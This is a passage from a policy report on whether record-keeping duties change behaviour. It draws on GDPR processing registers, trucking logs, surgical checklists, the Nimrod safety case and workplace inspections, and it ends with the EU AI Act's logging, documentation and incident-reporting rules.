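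Defenders of the duty usually argue that an organisation can't secure, delete or disclose data that it doesn't know it has. AK Europa's *Consultation 4th omnibus package opening GDPR*, from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argues that keeping a register of their data processing shows companies clearly how they process personal data and helps them make correct decisions, including about the use of AI. EDPB and EDPS (2025), a joint opinion by the EU's board of national data protection regulators and the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions, also treats the register as a very useful aid to compliance.

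The argument is strongest for requests that require a complete search. Suppose a customer's data sit in five systems, including the chatbot supplier's, and she asks the retailer to erase them all. If each system has a 90% chance of being on the register, independently of the others, and staff search only the listed systems, the chance of complete erasure is:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%**

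With a 99% chance for each system, the chance that the customer gets what she asked for would be 95%. A small improvement in the inventory would therefore have a large effect on the outcome. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if staff use the register when a request arrives.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some kinds of protection require an inventory, but an inventory alone is not enough for any of them. The practical dispute is whether a legal duty to keep inventories produces ones that people use. A company with complicated systems would need some kind of list even without the law.

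### When documents decided the case

In May 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a position close to the critics' view of the register. It ruled in case C-60/22 that processing is not unlawful merely because an organisation lacks a complete record of it or the required agreement on shared responsibility. A German court had been unsure whether it could use an asylum applicant's electronic file, because the migration office had not shown that it had either document. The applicant could not have the file erased on that ground, although a regulator could still order the office to correct its records.

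Documents matter more when the dispute is about whether an organisation took enough care. After hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, some of those affected claimed compensation. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held in case C-340/21 that a breach alone does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. A controller can offer dated risk analyses and test results as evidence. Without them it may lose even if its security was reasonable, so the ruling gives controllers a reason to keep good evidence but not necessarily to improve security.

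Volkswagen's case shows that a penalty for poor documents can have little connection to harm. In 2019 Austrian police stopped a test car with external cameras that a contractor was using to develop a driver-assistance system. Lower Saxony's data protection authority fined Volkswagen €1.1 million in 2022. The car lacked signs telling other road users about the cameras, and the company had no processor contract with the contractor, no impact assessment, and no description of its security measures in the record of processing. The authority did not object to the research drives. The missing signs deprived passers-by of information, but the other three faults concerned paperwork, and Volkswagen corrected all four promptly.

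Impact assessments have had more influence on what organisations do. In 2023 Snap launched My AI, a chatbot for users of its Snapchat app. That October the UK regulator, which enforces the same duty under British law, issued a preliminary notice in which it said that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. It warned that it might stop Snap from offering the chatbot in the UK. Snap carried out a more thorough assessment and showed the regulator what it had done to reduce the risks, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. The regulator had acted because the assessment was poor, and the threat to the product gave Snap a strong reason to improve it. It is unknown whether children were safer afterwards, because the regulator judged the assessment and the safeguards but published no measure of harm.

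In Denmark, the demand for a risk assessment led to a legal question that schools had not settled, which was whether they could let Google use pupils' data to improve its own products. In 2021 the regulator told the municipality of Helsingør to assess the risks of giving pupils Google laptops and software. It found the assessment inadequate and banned their use in July 2022, then suspended the ban that September to give the municipality time to fix the problems. After further documentation of where the pupils' data went, the regulator concluded in January 2024 that 53 municipalities had no legal basis for letting Google use some of the data in this way, and ordered them to comply. The case began with a parent's complaint, so a municipality that filed an equally poor assessment but drew no complaint might have heard nothing from the regulator.

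In both cases an outsider read the assessment and could stop the project. Most assessments have no such reader, which may be why so many of noyb's respondents think the outcome is fixed in advance. The cases are also a biased sample, since an assessment that led a company to abandon a bad idea before launch would lead to no enforcement decision.

### The plan to exempt more companies

The EU is about to reduce the duty to keep a register. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees unless their processing is likely to put people at high risk. According to the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, this would replace the existing exemption for organisations with fewer than 250. The proposal is part of Omnibus IV, a package of simplification measures that extends reliefs for small companies to a new category of "small mid-caps".

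Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a higher limit in a provisional deal announced on 9 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026). Under the deal, a small mid-cap must employ fewer than 1,000 people and have either turnover of no more than €200 million or total assets of no more than €172 million. The member states' representatives confirmed the text on 26 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026). Parliament approved the package in late November, and Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) confirms that the vote covered the exemption from the register. The Council must still formally adopt the new rules before they can come into force, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

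The Commission expects the change to save about €66 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) reaches that figure in several steps. It starts with 26 million small and medium-sized companies and assumes that the 38% with employees, about 10 million, have to keep a register. It then assumes that 90% of those do no high-risk processing, and that half of the remaining 9 million spend half an hour a year on the register:

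**4.5 million companies × 0.5 hours × €29.40 an hour ≈ €66 million**

The saving comes to €14.70 a year for each company that saves anything. The small mid-caps, for which the package is named, would save only about €560,000 in total under the European Commission's original definition. The Commission admits that it has no data to support the assumptions about how many companies would qualify or how long they spend on their registers. It adds that some companies that drop the register could later face fines or compensation claims that better records would have helped them avoid.

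In the noyb survey, 43% of professionals at companies with fewer than 250 employees said they spent more than a fifth of their time on records of processing. For someone working 40 hours a week, that is more than eight hours a week, compared with the Commission's estimate of half an hour a year. Neither figure is reliable. A small company with a privacy professional on its staff probably handles far more data than a bakery, and noyb's respondents exaggerated their hours. But if the true figure is even a few hours a year, the savings are several times what the Commission estimated.

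noyb takes the 43% as a sign that small companies keep registers even when the law does not require it, and concludes that a wider exemption will change little. The inference is shaky, since the present exemption is so narrow that many of these companies are obliged to keep one.

There are better reasons to expect a small effect. Roccia explains in *A view from Brussels* that a company must still work out whether its processing is high-risk before it can stop keeping the register, which could easily take longer than half an hour. Companies that have to appoint a data protection officer must generally keep the register too, unless the processing is incidental to their main business and unlikely to pose a high risk. Public authorities get no exemption. Roccia expects many organisations to keep recording at least part of their processing because they need the overview.

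Regulators welcomed the simplification despite their praise for the register. AK Europa opposes it and warns that it could weaken people's rights and make the law harder to enforce. The simplification would probably let the retailer with the chatbot delete its register if it had 600 employees, modest turnover and no high-risk processing. The retailer would still have to find and erase a customer's conversations when she asked.

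## Why do some record-keeping duties improve conduct and others only produce documents?

Record-keeping duties tend to change the behaviour they record, as long as somebody checks the records. This reduces harm only if that behaviour was causing the harm and people don't start taking a similar risk that the records miss. Evidence from trucking, surgery, factory pollution and workplace inspections shows that recorded behaviour often changes without harm falling.

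### Truck drivers' electronic logs

US truck drivers may drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, a limit meant to keep exhausted people off the road. For decades they wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which they often falsified, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). Since 18 December 2017 nearly all of them have had to use an electronic logging device, which records when the truck is moving. The transport department expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

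Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, using a difference-in-differences design. They compared small companies, which had mostly waited for the law before installing the devices, with eight large companies that had installed them years earlier. The data covered four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to 1 September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

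After the mandate, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small companies did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen.

The likely reason is that most long-distance drivers are paid only for the miles they drive. A driver who lost three hours at a loading dock could once drive late into the night and falsify the logbook. The device makes that harder, but the driver can still cover the last 500 miles at 65 miles an hour instead of 55, which saves about 84 minutes. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people who can no longer break one rule unnoticed break another instead.

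A rough calculation shows how the two changes could cancel out. In a 2006 government study of large truck crashes, which the National Academies cite, investigators associated driver fatigue with 13% of the trucks involved and driving too fast for the conditions with 22.9%. If each kind of crash had changed in proportion to the matching violations, the total would hardly have moved:

**change in crashes ≈ (22.9% × 0.26) − (13% × 0.43) ≈ 6.0% − 5.6% ≈ +0.4%**

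This is only an illustration, because the categories overlap, investigators assigned them by judgement, and violations are an imperfect guide to crashes. But it shows why a large improvement in the recorded behaviour does not necessarily make the roads safer.

Drivers can still misreport some of their hours. The device detects movement, so a driver can record time spent waiting at a dock as off duty, which leaves more of the working day for driving.

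In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, an industry analyst challenges the finding on speed. The analyst compares speeding violations in the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 with those in the eight months after, and finds that they fell sharply across the industry. The analyst credits fleet-management systems, often sold with the logging devices, that show a truck's speed to the company's office. Both findings may be right, since large fleets have managers who can watch their drivers' speed and a driver who owns one truck does not. The mandate was also already in force for more than three months of the analyst's "before" period.

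The finding on crashes is less certain than the finding on hours. Nationally, weekly truck crashes rose from 1,717 before the mandate to 1,912 under light enforcement, then fell to 1,703 under strict enforcement, according to Land Line, the magazine of a truckers' association that had opposed the rule. Light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, so winter weather could explain much of the rise. The comparison with large companies accounts for the weather, but crashes at very small and very large companies may have been following different trends anyway. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an early account of the work in MHL News, reports that adjusting for freight volumes and newly registered companies did not change the researchers' conclusion.

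The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), has not settled whether electronic recorders make trucking safer. An earlier study it published compared trucks with and without the recorders, and the results matched the safety benefits the agency expected. But companies had chosen whether to buy the recorders, and careful companies may have been more likely to do so. According to FMCSA's *The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (2023), the share of driver inspections that found a breach of the driving and duty limits fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% in December 2021. The report adds that the pandemic, new hours rules and a new drug-testing database make the recorders' effect on safety hard to isolate.

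The electronic logging mandate reduced paperwork. FMCSA estimates that a driver's daily log takes 2.5 minutes on a device, compared with six on paper. So a record-keeping duty can produce more accurate records, less paperwork and better compliance without any clear gain in safety.

### Ontario's surgical checklists

Operating teams use a surgical safety checklist to confirm essentials aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In a 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced it. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

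Ontario hospitals reported complying with the policy almost at once, using a surgical safety checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patient outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist.

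| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days (adjusted) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Surgical complications (adjusted) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the checklists may still have helped. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. The plausible range for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out anything like the halving of deaths that had made checklists famous.

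The study had no comparison group of hospitals without checklists. But surgical results tend to improve over time anyway, so this weakness would normally make a checklist look more effective than it was.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without having the conversation the checklist was meant to prompt. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted the compliance figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Hospitals measured their own compliance, often by having a theatre nurse note whether the team had completed the checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals later reported 99% or 100% compliance, so the public and the ministry can't use these figures to identify which hospitals are using the checklist properly.

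Other research gives this explanation some support. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklists were complete. Urbach and colleagues point out that selection probably explains much of this, since a team racing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports better evidence from a randomised trial. The researchers introduced the checklist in random order across surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. So the checklist can work, at least where researchers closely monitor how staff use it.

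Canadian clinicians who had helped introduce checklists across the country criticised the Ontario study's method in a rebuttal published by Longwoods, and worried that patients would suffer if hospitals lost interest in checklists. Their case for the checklist doesn't justify the mandate, though, because Ontario required hospitals to report using a checklist but not to train surgical teams together first. In most of the earlier studies that found large benefits, hospitals had combined the checklist with team training or a much broader safety system.

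### How compliance becomes symbolic

Ontario's figures are consistent with symbolic compliance, in which an organisation creates documents and offices to show that it follows a rule but does not change its conduct. The idea comes mainly from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how US employers responded to civil rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that the law banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These could reduce discrimination, but an employer could also adopt all of them without changing how it hired.

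Edelman also argues that regulators and courts come to accept the documents as compliance. Managers and their lawyers decide what a vague duty means in practice, other companies copy their answer, and judges eventually take it as the standard. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of antidiscrimination policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether the policies worked.

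In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors, who can't watch everything an organisation does, instead examine its system for controlling itself. The organisation then has a reason to build a system that is easy to examine. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The audited system may have little connection to the real work, so that one department produces files while everyone else works as before. Or the audit may change the real work, so that a teacher or nurse spends the day on whatever leaves a record. Cunningham gave an example of what Power feared in complaining that companies had designed their Sarbanes-Oxley controls to be easy to audit.

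Ari Waldman applied Edelman's argument to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), using interviews with people who do privacy work. Waldman found that companies often turned broad legal duties into forms, training sessions and software bought from compliance vendors, which had little influence on the engineers who designed the products. The privacy professionals in noyb's survey made a similar complaint about their risk assessments.

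These accounts explain how a duty can turn into mere paperwork, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Interviews and court opinions can't show how much discrimination or misuse of data there would have been without the documents. The same policy can also be empty at one company and effective at another. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to bring more women and Black employees into management. The broadest gains came after employers made somebody responsible, through a written affirmative action plan, a committee or a dedicated member of staff. So some structures that look symbolic seem to have worked, particularly those that gave a named person the job of changing the result.

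### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades.

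The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Preparing it was supposed to uncover this kind of danger. BAE Systems, which made the aircraft, and the defence ministry team that managed the fleet did that work between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have exposed the risk of fire.

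The work failed at several points:

- Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the exercise as documentation of a known answer.
- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards it had listed "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work.
- QinetiQ indicated that it was satisfied without having read BAE Systems' reports.
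- In November 2004 a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod. The ministry team did not grasp what this meant for the rest of the fleet.

Counting the documents would have revealed none of this. The ministry had a hazard log, manufacturer's reports, meeting minutes and the support of an independent adviser. Anyone who had opened the reports and counted the unresolved hazards could have seen that the analysis was incomplete. The chain for reviewing records failed at two steps, because nobody had captured the most important warning and nobody read the entries that would have revealed the gap.

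The false file may also have been worse than no file, because it gave the people responsible for the aircraft a reason to stop looking for dangers. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming such documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove safety. He also recommended that the documents be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment.

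This case shows how a thorough-looking file can miss a fatal hazard, but not how often that happens. It is one disaster, and inquiries do not investigate the aircraft that a good safety case kept from crashing. The review also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the defence ministry, so a better document might have received just as little attention.

### When the regulator doesn't know the answer

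Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation* why regulators often cannot replace documentation requirements with direct instructions to companies. Requiring a particular technology, such as a filter on every chimney, works if the same filter suits most factories. Limiting the result, such as the pollution leaving the chimney, works if somebody can measure it. If factories differ widely and the result is hard to measure, neither approach works well, but the regulator can still require each company to analyse its own risks, write a plan and keep records of following it. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and a standard example is food safety rules that require producers to identify where contamination could occur.

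The argument is that managers know their own operations better than officials do. The manager of a paint factory, for example, knows which solvent the cleaning crew wastes, while an official would need weeks to find out. The duty to plan makes the manager examine that waste, which may be worth fixing anyway because solvent costs money.

The US state laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals are the best test of this argument. Bennear found an extra reduction in releases under these laws, which Coglianese has since put at roughly 30%. Factories under these laws were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing the process so that it creates less toxic waste. That matters because a factory can lower its reported releases by changing how it estimates them, but new equipment or a different solvent is harder to fake.

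By Coglianese's account, the benefit was no longer detectable after about six years. The first plan may find the cheap improvements and leave little for the second. Updating the plan may also become a clerical task, as Edelman and Power would predict. A regulator should end the duty if few improvements remain, but enforce it more strictly if companies have stopped looking for them.

A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states adopted their programmes and how they designed them. It found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke. But according to the study, closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Reported releases may rise because factories that expect checks start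 including releases they used to leave out, or fall because factories that expect no checks can report flattering figures.

Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning duties is strongest where the regulator can't easily measure results, but a regulator in that position will also struggle to tell a serious plan from an empty one. This was less of a problem for the pollution laws, because a federal law already required US factories to report their releases every year. Regulators usually have no such figure to compare with a risk assessment for a new kind of software.

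### What an inspector adds

Research on workplace inspections helps show how much safety depends on outside checks. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers found a 9% fall in injuries and no harm to sales, credit ratings, jobs or wages.

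The inspectors in the Californian study could walk the floor, see an unguarded saw and order the employer to fix it. The study therefore supports inspection by someone with power to act, but it provides little evidence about audits done only on paper, like those under HIPAA.

A much larger test produced a smaller effect. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, chose by lottery which of many dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 of them. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries in the year of the lottery and the next three years. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures calls it "highly suggestive".

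The 3% probably understates the effect of an inspection. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces selected for inspection, and they visited 24% of those not selected during the following three years. The injury counts also came from employers' own logs, so fuller record-keeping after an inspection may have hidden part of any improvement. In their published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same researchers followed the workplaces for five years and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, a 9% reduction.

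Inspections look cheap even on the lower estimate. Arnold Ventures reports 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection, and each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. That is roughly $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

Records can also help an agency with few inspectors decide where to send them, a use that has little to do with deterrence or self-examination. The 2023 paper found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where inspections would prevent the most, and nearly as many by sending them where it expected the most injuries. Predicting either requires data on past injuries, which employers must record by law. An injury log can therefore be useful even if it seems pointless to the factory that keeps it, provided the factory fills it in honestly.

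### Four conditions for a useful record

The results suggest that a record-keeping duty is likely to reduce harm under four conditions. Each can be tested, though the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Condition | How to test it | Evidence so far | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record concerns the hazard itself | See whether harm, measured from another source, falls when the recorded figure improves | Truck crashes did not fall with hours violations; the Nimrod file missed the fire risk | Causal evidence for the truck result, but inference and a case study for the reason |
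| Someone able to act reads it | Send alerts to a reviewer at some sites and not at others | The email-warning trial; restaurant theft reports; workplace inspections | Causal |
| False or empty records are detectable | Check a random sample against an independent source | Hours violations fell when devices replaced paper logs; Ontario's near-perfect reports; the Nimrod sign-off | Causal for trucks, otherwise case studies |
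| Conduct cannot easily shift elsewhere | Measure risky behaviour that the record does not cover | Unsafe driving rose at small trucking companies | Causal, but from one disputed study |

The reader in the second condition can be someone other than a regulator. Factory managers, for example, were probably the main readers of their own pollution plans, and they could order a different solvent the same week. But authority to act is not enough, as the long delay at Philips showed.

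Checks also have to be frequent enough to deter violations. Before the trucking mandate, inspectors found intentional hours violations, such as false logs, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The rate fell to 6% under strict enforcement and then levelled off. MHL News attributes the plateau to the rarity of roadside inspections, which leaves some drivers willing to risk a violation. Another weakness is that manufacturers of the logging devices certify their own products as meeting the federal standard.

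The first and fourth conditions conflict. A narrow record of one hazard is easier to read, but it leaves more room to shift risk to hazards it doesn't cover. Adding speed to the truck log would close one gap, but it would give inspectors more to read, and drivers might then save time by skipping brake checks. No study has varied all four conditions together. Trucking would be a good place to start, because a regulator could randomly choose some small companies to have their speed monitored as well as their hours, then compare their crash rates with those of the other companies.

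## What records do AI laws now require?

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to write technical files on high-risk AI systems, log what the systems do and report serious incidents. Its rules on creating and keeping these records are much more specific than its rules on reading them, and most of these rules don't apply until December 2027. The best early evidence on compliance with an AI record-keeping law comes from New York City. Researchers there found few of the audits that employers must publish on their hiring software, and the city seldom checked for violations.

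### The EU's list of records

High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act puts some duties on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a retailer a program that scores job applications, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

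In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The main record-keeping duties in the amended text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are these:

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) | National authorities and certification bodies |
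| Event logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request to the provider (Article 21) |
| Plan for monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation | National authorities |
| Serious incident report (Article 73) | Provider | No period in Article 73 | The authority where the incident happened |

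Before selling the system, the provider must finish the technical documentation and then keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, so it resembles a medical device's design file.

The gap between keeping design files for ten years and logs for six months could matter. Suppose the retailer's program rejects a woman in January, and in September she learns that it may have been marking women down. An authority could still get the design file, but the retailer might have deleted the log of her application in July. The retailer would then have to argue that six months was long enough for a hiring tool. Data protection law can also require a shorter period.

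Neither company has to keep logs that it doesn't control. If the program runs on the software company's servers, the retailer may hold no logs. The software company may have a similar problem if it built the program on another firm's AI model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, warn that such providers may struggle to get the technical information they need to show compliance. Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on information and access. But a small software company may have as little bargaining power with a large AI developer as noyb's respondents reported having with cloud hosts.

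### What has to be in a log?

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

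The article lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces on a street camera against a watchlist. Their logs must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

There is no such list for the hiring program, so the provider has to decide whether to log each applicant's score, the version of the program that produced it, and whether a recruiter overruled it.

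There is a good case for the general wording, because the same article covers exam marking, border control and power grids, and a single list of fields would suit few of them. Requiring logs to serve a purpose can also be stricter than listing fields, since a log with 50 fields would still fall short if nobody could use it to identify a dangerous situation. But the provider first decides what is relevant, and a regulator may not review that decision until something has gone wrong. In Edelman's account, companies end up defining vague duties like this for themselves.

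In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) found that organisations often struggle to turn the Act's duties into verifiable controls and tests. One check the researchers propose, taken from an auditors' manual, is whether the system records its actions in logs that reveal tampering. Article 12 of the Act doesn't mention tampering, although an altered log could mislead any investigator who relied on it.

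### Who has to read the logs?

No article requires anyone to read the logs at regular intervals. Several duties would be hard to carry out without reading them, though.

Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system using the provider's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 13 requires those instructions to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

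The retailer's duties therefore depend largely on what the provider writes. If the instructions tell the retailer to compare men's and women's scores every month, the retailer has a clear duty to do so. If they only recommend "appropriate monitoring", the retailer could look at the logs once a year and argue that it had complied. Providers have mixed incentives, because strict instructions may put off customers but also shift some responsibility to them.

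Article 72 comes closest to requiring review. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the article doesn't specifically mention logs. A provider that combined results from many customers could detect a gradual decline that no single customer would notice, like the fall in accuracy of the stroke-detection program described earlier. Article 9 also requires regular review of the provider's process for managing risks, but not of the logs.

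HIPAA explicitly requires regular review, yet many hospitals neglected it. Companies could find the AI Act's monitoring duties easier to neglect, because they can dispute what those duties require.

The 2026 amendments also made the rules for the monitoring plan less prescriptive. The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply, to issue guidance that includes a template.

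### When providers must report an incident

A serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count, so a provider may have to report a hiring program that discriminates against women.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these limits depend on awareness, a provider that studies its logs closely may have to report a problem that a less careful competitor never notices. The main safeguard against this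 is the duty to analyse performance data under Article 72, so weak enforcement of that duty would also weaken incident reporting.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. This deadline should make it harder for reports to pile up unread, provided the authorities have enough staff.

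For AI in medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches. Separate EU laws on medical devices cover reports of injuries.

### Later dates, smaller firms and fines

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, it postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, will apply from 2 August 2028.

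Some systems may never have to comply. The rules will cover a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A hiring program that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years. Routine updates might not end the exemption, because a substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

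The amendments also give small mid-caps several reliefs that previously applied only to small and medium-sized companies. The AI Act defines small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of no more than €150 million or total assets of no more than €129 million, which are lower limits than those in the GDPR deal. These companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, which certification bodies must accept, and their quality management can be proportionate to their size. The logging articles contain no exemption for small companies. This division is sensible because writing a technical file takes staff time that a small firm may not have, while software can generate a log automatically.

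Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies only to prohibited uses of AI. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small companies and small mid-caps, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. A small mid-cap with turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined at most €3 million for a logging failure, while a company with the same turnover but 900 employees could be fined up to €15 million.

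### The missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised under the Act, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Orrick reports that the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were delayed.

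Two logging standards are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the logging capabilities that AI systems should have and how to structure the information, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is being written to support the AI Act. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

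The European standards bodies plan to publish their own standard on 30 May 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, which lists the standard as not yet harmonised. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 for the European version of the international standard. If both dates hold, companies will have about six months to adapt their software before the first deadline. A company that designs its logs earlier has to work from drafts and may need to change the logs later.

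### Rules outside the EU

Most rules elsewhere are narrower. Some, such as California's employment regulations and a Colorado law on automated decisions, cover decisions about individuals. Others, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover developers of the most powerful AI models. South Korea's AI Basic Act is broader and includes duties for "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. The table gives the rules as adopted.

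| Rule and start date | What must be recorded | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations, October 2025 | Data that automated decision systems use or produce, along with other personnel records | Four years | The state civil rights agency, and the parties to a lawsuit |
| California SB 53, January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, critical safety incidents | Five years for the unredacted version of a published document | The public for frameworks and model reports; the state emergency office for incidents |
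| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | Safety framework and safety incidents | In the bill first passed, five years beyond the model's deployment; later amended | The public for the published framework; state officials for incidents |
| Colorado SB 26-189, January 2027 | Records showing compliance with its rules on automated decisions | At least three years | The attorney general |
| South Korea AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Documents on safety measures for high-impact AI | Left to secondary rules | The science ministry |

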